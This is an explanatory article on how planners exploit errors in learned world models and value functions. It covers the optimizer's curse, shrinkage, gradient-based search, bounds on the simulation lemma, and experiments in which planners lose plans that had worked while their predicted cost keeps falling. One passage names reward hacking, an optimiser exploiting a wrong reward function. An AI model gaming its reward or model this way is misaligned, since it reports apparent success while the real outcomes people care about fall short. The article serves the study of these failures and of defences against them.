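# How planners exploit errors in learned world models and value functions

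## What does it mean to plan with a learned model?

Model exploitation is a failure in AI systems that choose actions by searching a learned model for the best predicted result. Some of the model's errors make bad actions look good, and the search finds those errors. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It occurs in robot control, game-playing programs and language model training, and engineers have been building defences against it since at least the 1990s.

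### States, rewards and returns

A robot is in a room divided by a wall with one door, and its goal is on the other side of the wall. The robot's *state* at any moment is its position, heading and speed. Each *action*, such as a command to the wheels, leads to a new state and yields a *reward*, which is a single number. Here the reward is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and it can be anything from a lookup table to a large neural network.

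The robot's task is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come. Usually the sum gives less weight to later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 twelve steps from now adds 0.9¹², about 0.28, to the return. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead the sum reaches. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

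The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between reward and *value*. Reward measures performance at one instant, while the value of a state is the return the robot can expect from that state onward. The doorway gives the robot no reward, but its value is high because the goal is just beyond it, so the robot needs some way to look ahead.

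### World models and value functions

A *world model* predicts the next state, and sometimes the reward, from the current state and an action. To train one, the engineer lets the robot drive around, records each transition (state, action, next state), and fits a function that predicts the next state from the state and action. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning robot control from very little data, trained its model to predict the change from one state to the next. To look further than one step, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model with another action. The resulting chain of predicted states is a *rollout*, and its length in steps is the *horizon*. If the third predicted position is wrong, the model computes the fourth from that wrong position, so errors carry forward through the rollout.

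A *value function*, or *critic*, skips the intermediate states and estimates the return directly. The handiest form for choosing actions is Q(s,a), the return that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The return from here equals the reward for this step plus γ times the return from the next state. That relation is the Bellman equation, and training turns it into an update rule:

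Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′,a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and a′ is the action the policy would take there. (In the variant called Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest Q in s′.) The arrow means replacing the old value if the values are stored in a table, or taking some training steps to reduce the squared difference between the two sides if Q is a neural network. The update gives 1 for the last step before the goal, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the step before that, then 0.81, and so on, so the value of the goal spreads back through the door to the robot's starting point.

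Researchers call this procedure *bootstrapping* because the target of the update contains one of the critic's own estimates. The reward r and next state s′ come from the recorded data, but the policy chooses the next action a′, and the data may contain no example of a′ in s′. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists this problem among the largest obstacles to learning values from a fixed dataset.

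### Three ways to optimise against a model

Errors in a learned model start to cause trouble when something optimises against the model. This usually happens in one of three ways.

The robot can search for a plan when it needs to act. A planner proposes many sequences of wheel commands, simulates each one in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards, and keeps the sequence with the highest total. Often the robot then carries out only the first command, observes where it ended up, and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

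Alternatively, the engineer can do the optimising in advance by training a policy on imagined rollouts. PILCO, for example, calculates how the predicted reward would change with each parameter of the policy, and adjusts the parameters to increase it. When the robot moves, the finished policy maps states to actions without any search, but its parameters reflect thousands of comparisons made inside the model.

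The robot can also do without a world model and take whichever action the critic rates highest. When actions are continuous, as with motor torques, engineers usually train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly. Levine and colleagues point out that the basic problem is the same with or without an actor. If some unfamiliar action has an erroneously large Q, the optimisation will tend towards it.

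### Why a low training error is weak evidence

Suppose a careful operator drove the robot while the engineer recorded. The recordings show the robot going through the door or turning away from the wall, but never colliding with it. A network can fit these transitions to within a millimetre and still have learned only that driving forward moves the robot forward. It may well predict that a robot driven at the wall comes out on the other side. Say the route through the wall takes seven steps and the route through the door takes thirteen. The robot gets a reward of 1 on the last step, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first, so the predicted returns are 0.9⁶, about 0.53, for the wall and 0.9¹², about 0.28, for the door. The planner therefore picks the route through the wall, but the wall stops the real robot and the return is 0.

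Checking the model on recordings kept back from training would not help, because those contain no collisions either. Fitting a world model is supervised learning, so the model can be expected to be accurate only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Planning aims to find something better than the recorded behaviour, so the planner is likely to query the model on inputs unlike that data, which are called *out-of-distribution*. Deisenroth and Rasmussen point out that many functions fit the same few data points, and that if the engineer settles on one of them, its long-range predictions away from the data are "essentially arbitrary" but still made with full confidence.

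A network with a tiny error on the recorded data can still fail badly in use. Levine and colleagues describe a calculation from earlier work on imitation, in which a network copies a perfect driver and picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the recorded states. Over a task of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states where the network's error rate is no longer ε. If the network can also train on the states it reaches by its own driving, the bound grows only with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1. Unlike the imitator, a planner also selects for high predictions, which adds a statistical bias.

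Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, encountered this problem with a simulated cart that has to move an upright pole quickly to a new position without dropping it. Schneider learned the model from 50 data points, collected while a simple controller balanced the pole near the target, and then computed the best policy as if the model were correct. The policy worked from a starting distance of 12 units but crashed from farther away, because the best path under the model involved pole angles and speeds far from those in the data.

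Schneider then gave the same 50 data points to a planner that averaged over the model's uncertainty about each next state. Starting 17 units away, it succeeded on its first attempt at a cost of 12,393, keeping the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright. By the third attempt, with more data, the cost had fallen to 6,270. Both planners had the same data on the first attempt, so the crash is hard to attribute to anything except the earlier planner's trust in the model. This is only one toy problem, however, and it doesn't show how common the failure is.

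### What "model exploitation" means

Model exploitation is optimisation that raises the predicted return by using the model's errors, so that the real return falls short. The natural measure is the gap between the predicted and real returns of the plan the robot chose, which was 0.53 − 0 for the trip into the wall. A model that overrated every plan by the same amount would also produce a gap, but the robot would still choose the right plan. It therefore also matters what the rejected plan would have earned, which was 0.28 for the door.

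A stricter definition looks only at rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Rankings are what matter when choosing a policy, but almost every model is exploitable by this definition. The paper proves that on any rich enough set of policies, such as the set of all stationary ones, a model either reproduces the true ranking exactly or reverses some pair (leaving aside the degenerate case where all policies score the same). Reversing two nearly equal policies barely affects the robot's return, so the paper goes on to a graded version of the definition. The gap in return is more useful for judging experiments.

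The term "model exploitation" is newer than the problem it describes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the underlying ideas in reinforcement learning to control theory and cites Schneider for an early use of "exploit". In Schneider's title, though, the word refers to an engineer using uncertainty estimates to avoid crashes. In 2011, Deisenroth and Rasmussen used "model bias" to mean the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. In 2018, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues described policies as exploiting the regions where a model lacks data. "Model exploitation" became established as a term after papers by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019.

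### Learning online and offline

If the robot learns *online*, its collision with the wall goes into the dataset, the engineer refits the model, and the next plan uses the door. When a mistaken prediction leads the planner to choose a plan, carrying out that plan produces the data that refutes the prediction. PILCO works this way. It fits a model, optimises a policy inside the model, tries the policy once on the real machine, adds the new data and repeats. On a real cart with a pendulum attached, it learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience.

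The correction comes only after the mistake, and some mistakes do too much damage. Schneider was thinking of production lines, where managers want faster responses but cannot risk losing much output while the controller learns.

In *offline* learning, the dataset is fixed and the robot cannot try anything before deployment. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the data are records of what physicians did and nobody would try a half-trained policy on patients. With no new data, the prediction about the wall is never corrected. The problem is worse for critics, because each round of Bellman updates copies the overestimated values into more states.

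Offline learning can still work with ordinary methods if the data are varied enough. Levine and colleagues report that standard algorithms can do very well when the recorded actions are uniformly random, because no action is unfamiliar. They also describe QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that learned an effective policy from about 500,000 logged grasps, although further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

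### Ensemble disagreement

A robot that cannot test its predictions would still benefit from knowing which of them are based on data. The usual tool is an *ensemble* of several networks, say five, trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. Near the door, all five have to fit the same transitions, so they agree. At the wall, the data don't constrain them, so one network may predict that the robot stops while another predicts that it ends up on the far side. The spread of the predictions, called *ensemble disagreement*, serves as an estimate of uncertainty. Ensembles of critics work the same way, with a spread of Q-values instead of positions.

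In statistical theory, each network should get its own random resample of the data. Levine and colleagues note that researchers mostly skip this step because they have seen little benefit from it. The more serious weakness is that similar networks can make the same mistake. If all five have learned that the forward command always moves the robot forward, all five will predict that it passes through the wall, and their disagreement will be close to zero where it should be large.

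### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the experimental evidence on offline learning comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators. The algorithm learns from the dataset alone, and running the finished policy in the simulator then measures its actual reward. *D4RL* uses simulators because it is hard to estimate from real-world logs how well a policy would perform when it takes actions missing from those logs.

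The tasks include mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen, but the ones that come up most often are three simulated bodies that have to move forward, called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each has several datasets, which differ in where the data came from:

- random: a policy with random initial weights and no training
- medium: a policy whose training the researchers stopped early
- medium-replay: everything recorded during training up to that medium level
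- medium-expert: expert data and worse data in equal parts

Results appear as a normalised score, 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135, so a policy with a return of 6,000 scores 50.6. Scores can go above 100 or below 0. All the datasets for one body share the same reference values, so scores on the random and medium data are directly comparable.

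The score measures only the real return. A method that scores 20 may have heavily exploited errors in its model, or it may just have learned very little. We also need the predicted return to tell which.

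## Why does picking the best-looking plan pick out the model's errors?

Part of the gap between predicted and real return comes from choosing the plan with the highest predicted return. The gap appears even when the model doesn't overrate plans on average, and it affects anyone who ranks options by noisy estimates and takes the top one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

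### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans all have a true return of 0. The model's estimate of each plan contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85 even though the plan's true return is 0.

The average disappointment grows with the number of plans. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web reference on this statistic, gives 1.54 for 10 plans and 2.51 for 100. The average is about 3.24 for 1,000 plans and only about 6.45 for ten billion. It grows slowly because the average for n plans can never exceed √(2 ln n). If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, all these averages are five times as large.

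The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof that works for any unbiased estimates. The chosen plan has at least as high an estimate as the truly best plan, or the planner would not have chosen it, and at most as high a true return. Its estimate minus its true return is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best plan. Because the estimates are unbiased, the difference for the truly best plan averages 0, so the difference for the chosen plan averages 0 or more.

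Three equally good plans are an extreme case. If the true returns are −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the planner finds the best plan 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. With true returns of −3, 0 and 3, it finds the best plan 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures are from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). A mistake in the original simulation had understated the effect, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, and the old table still circulates, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

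Shared errors also weaken the effect. Suppose two plans have the same true return, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the planner has a 75% chance of picking an overestimated plan, because it does so whenever at least one estimate is too high. If the two errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average. In a learned world model, similar plans pass through similar states, so their estimates share the same errors. A planner that scores 1,000 slight variations of one plan therefore samples far fewer than 1,000 independent errors.

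A 2026 post also called *The optimizer's curse*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate of a decision's outcome, and that the decision itself may still be sensible. When all the errors are the same size and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The planner chooses badly when some plans have much larger errors than others, as is usual with a learned model.

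### When unfamiliar plans have larger errors

Say a planner scores 200 plans using a model whose estimates are all unbiased. Half of the plans stay close to the recorded data. Each of these is truly worth 1, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The other 100 plans go into states that the data don't cover. Each of these is worth 0, and its estimate has a standard error of 1.

The highest estimate among the familiar plans averages 1 + 0.1 × 2.51, or about 1.25. Among the unfamiliar plans, it averages 0 + 1 × 2.51, or about 2.51. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan in more than 9,999 searches out of 10,000, and earns 0 when it could have earned 1. It does so even though nothing in the model favours unfamiliar plans, because their estimates are more widely spread and the planner picks the highest one.

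Even with only 10 unfamiliar plans among the 100 familiar ones, the planner would choose a worthless plan about two times in three. Considering more plans makes the prediction worse. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans, the chosen plan's estimated return rises to about 3.24, but its real return is still 0.

A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ran a small version of this with boxes of gold coins. One box had a reliable label of 50. Nine others each held 45 coins, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so anyone who trusted them would have taken the box marked 60 and ended up with 45 coins instead of 50.

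Learned value functions can have the same problem without any world model, because each Q-learning update takes the maximum of the estimated values and so repeats the selection.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust each estimate before comparing them. The planner starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how much plans tend to be worth before it has seen any estimates. It then combines the prior with the estimate by Bayes' rule and ranks the plans by the result. If both the prior and the errors are normal, the adjustment is simple. The planner moves each estimate towards the prior mean, keeping only a fraction

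k = (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

of the distance between them. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

In the example, let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. For the unfamiliar plans, the error variance is 1, so k = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. For the familiar plans, the error variance is 0.01, so k = 0.25/0.26, about 0.96.

| | Familiar plans | Unfamiliar plans |
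|---|---|---|
| True return | 1 | 0 |
| Standard error of the estimates | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average best estimate | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| Fraction kept, k | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Average best estimate after shrinkage | 1.20 | 0.50 |

Now the planner typically picks a familiar plan. The 0.50 is still too high, because the prior allows unfamiliar plans to vary in value when they are all worth 0. But the planner's choice depends on the order of the plans, which is right.

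Shrinkage works because it computes the average true return given the planner's estimates, which is the quantity the planner needs. An unbiased estimate is only guaranteed to be correct on average for a given true return. If the prior and the error sizes are correct, the shrunken estimate for the chosen plan equals, on average, the return the plan delivers, and the curse disappears.

That condition may not hold. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 2 raises k for the unfamiliar plans to 0.8. Their best estimate then shrinks only to 2.01, and the planner goes back to picking worthless plans. (In this example, the switch happens at a prior standard deviation of about 1.) The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) observes that people who are unsure will usually choose a prior that is wider than the real distribution, so some of the bias survives the correction.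 A partial fix, which the post takes from Smith and Winkler, is to use the estimates to help set the prior mean.

Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from, and offers a method that doesn't need a prior. The planner sets a minimum acceptable return, then calculates how far each plan's estimate could be too high, in units of its own error, with the true return still reaching that minimum. It picks the plan with the largest margin. With a minimum of 0.8, the best familiar plan has a margin of (1.25 − 0.8)/0.1 = 4.5 units and the best unfamiliar plan has (2.51 − 0.8)/1 = 1.7, so the planner picks the familiar plan. If the minimum is above about 1.11, however, it picks the unfamiliar plan again, so the result depends on the choice of minimum instead of the choice of prior.

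Both methods also need the error sizes, and for a learned model this is probably the harder requirement. If the planner assigns the unfamiliar plans an error of 0.1, like the rest, shrinkage only lowers 2.51 to 2.41. A neural network that gives confident predictions far from its training data causes this mistake. Much of the work on defences against model exploitation is therefore about estimating how wrong the model might be where nobody has checked it.

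### Gradient search and adversarial images

The planner in these examples scores a list of plans and keeps the best. Many planners instead use the gradient. They calculate how the predicted return would change with each number in the plan, then adjust all the numbers at once to increase the predicted return. When a plan has many numbers, this can find the model's errors far faster than trying plans at random.

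Suppose the model's error is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the planner can change each input by 0.01 in either direction. Each change then adds or subtracts 0.0001. If the planner picks the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The best of 1,000 random tries adds about 0.032 to the prediction. But a single gradient calculation gives the planner the sign of every weight. If the planner moves each input in the direction of its weight's sign, it adds 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the prediction, about 30 times as much.

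The same arithmetic helps explain *adversarial images*, which an attacker has altered by a tiny amount in every pixel so that they look unchanged to a person but an otherwise accurate classifier mislabels them. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) compares this with planning. A trained network with high-dimensional inputs can be very steep in places, so that a small change to the input causes a large change in the output, and a planner that follows the gradient runs into these places.

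The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker maximises the classifier's error, while a planner maximises the predicted return, which is the real return plus an error. The gradient of the predicted return is the sum of the gradients of those two parts, so the planner will mostly make real improvements where the real return improves steeply, and mostly exploit errors where it is nearly flat. An adversarial image also has to stay close to a real one, but a plan can move as far from the recorded data as the limits on the actions allow. Steep gradients don't always lead to exploitation, because they can also make the optimiser get stuck.

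*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* presents a planner, GRASP, that adjusts the actions together with the imagined states between them. GRASP blocks the gradient with respect to the states that go into the model, so it can use the gradient to improve an action but not to push a state towards a region where the model is wrong. The gradient can still push actions towards the model's errors, though a robot's action usually takes far fewer numbers to describe than its camera image.

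Another approach is to repair the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) borrows a defence from image classification. During training, the method looks for small changes to a recorded state or action that would most increase the model's prediction error, and trains the model on those altered inputs. This made the predicted outcome vary more smoothly as the plan changed, which helps gradient search. But the altered inputs stay close to the recorded data, and a plan can end up far from it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats failed plans as adversarial examples of the world model and measures how often real planners produce them.

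### Why an imperfect model misranks some policies

Selection and gradient search can only exploit errors that already exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect model almost always reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and the proof shows what an exception would require.

Write J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for the return that the model predicts. A reversed pair consists of two policies, π and π′, with

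J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A policy here is a list of numbers giving the probability of each action in each state, and changing those numbers slightly produces a nearby policy. A set of policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and all policies close enough to it.

At any policy inside such a subset, the real return and the predicted return each have a gradient, which is the direction in which that return rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some direction increases the predicted return and decreases the real one. Moving the policy a small step forward and a small step back along that direction gives two policies that form a reversed pair.

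So the model can avoid exploitation only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the subset. The proof then uses the fact that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The values of such a function on a small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients agree in direction throughout the subset, they therefore agree across the whole space of policies, and the model ranks every policy correctly.

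*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the reversals also affect policies good enough for a planner to consider, because the set of all policies within any margin of the best one, however small, contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The theorem also covers the case where the model predicts states correctly but has the wrong reward function. Researchers call exploiting that kind of error *reward hacking*, and Joar Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for it in 2022.

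A finite set of policies contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't apply there. If the states and actions are finite, a planner that always picks the same action in a given state is choosing from a finite set of policies, and an imperfect model could rank all of them correctly. No one has found general conditions that guarantee a correct ranking.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

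The paper's graded definition counts only reversals above a certain size. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there is a pair π and π′ such that π beats π′ by more than ε in reality, but π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. There is a positive result for this definition, and it depends on how quickly small errors in a model add up over time.

The standard tool is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts rewards correctly. Let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. If δ = 0.01, for example, the model might predict a 1% chance of slipping for a robot that never slips. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The original lemma guarantees that the predicted return of any fixed policy is within δh(h − 1) of its real return.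 The error grows with the square of the horizon because, roughly, the prediction can go wrong at h steps, and each mistake can throw off the predicted later reward by up to h.

For long horizons this bound is too generous to be of use. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02 it permits an error of 198, although no return can be higher than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The old proof lets the model misplace a fresh 2% of the probability at every step, and over enough steps that adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the share that is still in the right place, which after t steps is at least (1 − δ)^t. The largest possible error in the return is then

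B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For the same numbers, B is about 66. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no smaller bound is possible. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The difference in return between the two is exactly B.

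The lemma bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment. It therefore also limits how much a planner can lose by choosing the policy that looks best in the model. If the gap is at most B for every policy, the model's estimate can be too low by B for the truly best policy and too high by B for the chosen one, so the loss is at most 2B.

The positive result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* follows in a few lines. For the model to reverse a pair by more than ε on both sides, its errors on the two policies have to add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so if B is no larger than ε, no such pair exists. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds, the *safe horizon*:

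H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε = 1, which means tolerating reversals worth up to one step of maximum reward, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001. The model has to be a hundred times more accurate for the planner to plan about nine times as far ahead.

That ratio is discouraging partly because the tolerance is fixed. A reversal worth 1 is a much larger mistake when the largest possible return is 11 than when it is 101. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula for B gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001. With this looser tolerance, the horizon grows almost in proportion to the accuracy.

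The proofs of the guarantee assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot with continuous positions and speeds. The measure δ would be a poor fit for such a robot anyway, because it counts any misplaced probability in full, however close the prediction is. If the robot actually ends up at one exact point and the model predicts a point one millimetre away, then δ = 1. Lobel and Parr mention other work that avoids this problem by measuring distance between states.

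δ is also a maximum over every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded. For the robot in the divided room, the single false prediction about the wall makes δ equal to 1, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. A low average error on held-out recordings puts no limit on δ, so an engineer usually can't calculate the safe horizon for a learned model.

The bound describes the worst case, so it can also overstate the danger by a wide margin. The paper compares it with the actual reversals in some three-state examples at γ = 0.9, using policies that differ in a single number. In these examples, the kind of error evidently matters at least as much as the amount. One model with δ = 0.64 had a reversal worth 4.35, about half the bound of 8.52. Another had a larger error, δ = 0.81, but its worst reversal was only 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. A third model was otherwise accurate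 but had every prediction mixed 30% towards pure chance. Its δ was 0.14, yet it ranked all the policies correctly.

The theorem on reversals proves that a reversed pair exists, but an optimiser might never find it. The optimizer's curse gives a statistical reason why a search for high predictions would tend to select overrated policies, though the strength of this effect depends on how the errors are distributed. Only experiments can show whether real planners often find damaging reversals.

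### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

If errors build up with the horizon, a planner with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can happen, and their explanation again involves the number of candidates in a search.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the task's discount factor from the planner's. The task's determines how much the policy's real rewards count, and the planner can use a lower one when it computes its policy. Suppose the planner has the correct rewards but has to estimate the transitions from data. If its discount factor γ is 0, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors in the transitions can't affect its choice and it can choose only one policy (barring ties). As γ rises, more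 policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions. Jiang and colleagues prove that no policy leaves this group as γ increases, and that the group eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The more candidates a planner considers, the more likely it is that one looks good by luck. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a very flexible model fits the noise in its training data. Their bound on the planner's loss has two terms. The first comes from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as the planner's γ approaches the task's γ. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows with the planner's γ and with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidate policies,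 and it shrinks as data accumulate. The ceiling on the average highest error among n plans, √(2 ln n), grows at the same slow rate with the number of plans.

The bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate of the loss. If the task has γ = 0.99 and the planner uses γ = 0.6, the first term alone allows a loss of 97.5 times the maximum reward, while the largest possible return is 100 times that reward. The bounds do predict that some intermediate γ works best and that the best γ rises with more data.

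Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they generated many datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short recordings of random behaviour, fitted a model to each dataset and computed the best policy for a range of planning discount factors. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65 for every dataset size. They also chose the planning discount factor by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and scoring its policy on a model fitted to the rest. The resulting loss came close to that of the best fixed planning discount factor for each dataset size.

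They also found this pattern in a planner with an accurate simulator but limited computing time. The planner estimated the value of each action in a rock-collecting game by sampling possible futures. With 5,000 samples per decision, a fairly shallow search earned the most reward. The best depth increased at 20,000 samples and again at 100,000. The errors came from sampling rather than an inaccurate model, but the planner still had to choose among noisy estimates.

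In these random problems, a planner loses little by ignoring the distant future, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and rewards are scattered everywhere. The recorded actions are also random, so the data don't leave out any large region that the planner would steer toward.

The example of the robot and the wall has neither advantage. The false route through the wall is shorter than the real one through the door (7 steps against 13), so lowering γ increases the planner's preference for the false route. At γ = 0.6, the predicted returns are about 0.047 for the wall and 0.002 for the door, a ratio of more than 20, compared with about 2 at γ = 0.9. A hard cut-off after five steps would keep the planner from finding the false route, but also the door route, so no plan would score better than standing still.

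## Does a longer search in a learned model give better plans?

A longer search gives better plans up to a point. In one recent study, though, continuing the search made more than half of the planners fail on many problems they had already solved, while their predicted results kept improving.

### How planners search for actions

In most recent experiments, the planner works from camera images. A trained network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the world model predicts how actions change those numbers. The goal is also an image, for example one that shows the robot in the far room. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the latent state of the goal image. The distance between the two is the *predicted cost*, so a low predicted cost serves the same purpose as a high predicted return. Much of the evidence comes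 from three publicly available models of this kind, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM.

The most common search procedure is the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. With the settings released for DINO-WM, a plan consists of 25 moves, and each round of the search has four steps:

1. Draw 300 plans from a normal distribution, which has its own mean and standard deviation for every number in the plan.
2. Run each plan through the world model and calculate its predicted cost.
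3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest cost.
4. Change the means and standard deviations to those of the 30 plans.

Each round samples plans around the highest-scoring plans from the previous round, so the search gradually narrows to a single region. After 30 rounds, the planner has scored 9,000 plans, and it returns the mean of the final distribution.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also samples in rounds, but it uses a weighted average instead of a sharp cut-off. A plan's weight falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by a parameter called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a plan with a cost of 1 gets about 7.4 times (e²) the weight of a plan with a cost of 2.

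Gradient-based planning starts from a single plan, often a random one, and repeats the same update many times:

plan ← plan − η × (gradient of the predicted cost)

Here η is the step size. Many planners use *Adam*, a version of this update that adapts the step size for each number separately.

CEM returns an average of many plans, so a single plan with an extremely low predicted cost has little influence on the result. CEM may therefore be less affected by model errors than gradient search, and some researchers have described it that way.

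### Early evidence from 2019

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called planning an adversarial attack on the agent's own model, and expected better optimisers to be more prone to such attacks. In one example, a gradient-based planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. Its plan changed the valves abruptly. The reactor behaved very differently from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 300 kPa.

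On Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the model was good after a few episodes and neither CEM nor Adam exploited it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated body with more motors to control, both exploited the model, Adam much more than CEM. In one case the real return fell from one planning iteration to the next while the predicted return stayed high.

Their remedy was a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories. It changes unfamiliar trajectories much more than familiar ones, so the planner can subtract the size of the change from the predicted return as a penalty. On HalfCheetah, Adam without this penalty drove the simulator into unstable states and got no usable score. With the penalty, it averaged 12,796. CEM's score rose from 10,955 to 12,967, but the standard deviations were around 3,000, so that gain is less certain.

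### Running the plan after every round

The usual test of a planner counts how often it reaches the goal, with several chances to replan. This doesn't show what happens inside a single search, so *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* stopped the search after every round and ran the current plan in the simulator from the starting state.

The clearest case is a task called Wall, which closely resembles the example of the robot and the door. A simulated agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With DINO-WM and CEM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. CEM had a working plan at some round for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those.

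A search that moved at random between plans would also find and lose solutions, so the count alone doesn't prove that the model misled the planner. The researchers therefore compared the predicted costs of the failing plan and the earlier successful one. The failing plan's was lower on every problem where they could make the comparison (61 on Wall and 21 on a task with a robot arm and a cube).

They ran the same test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The table shows the share of solved problems that the final plan lost, and the success rate of the final plan with and without a repair called the round-trip check. (For MPPI, the share lost refers to the mean plan and the success rates to a sampled plan.)

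| Task | Model | Planner | Solved problems lost | Final success | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
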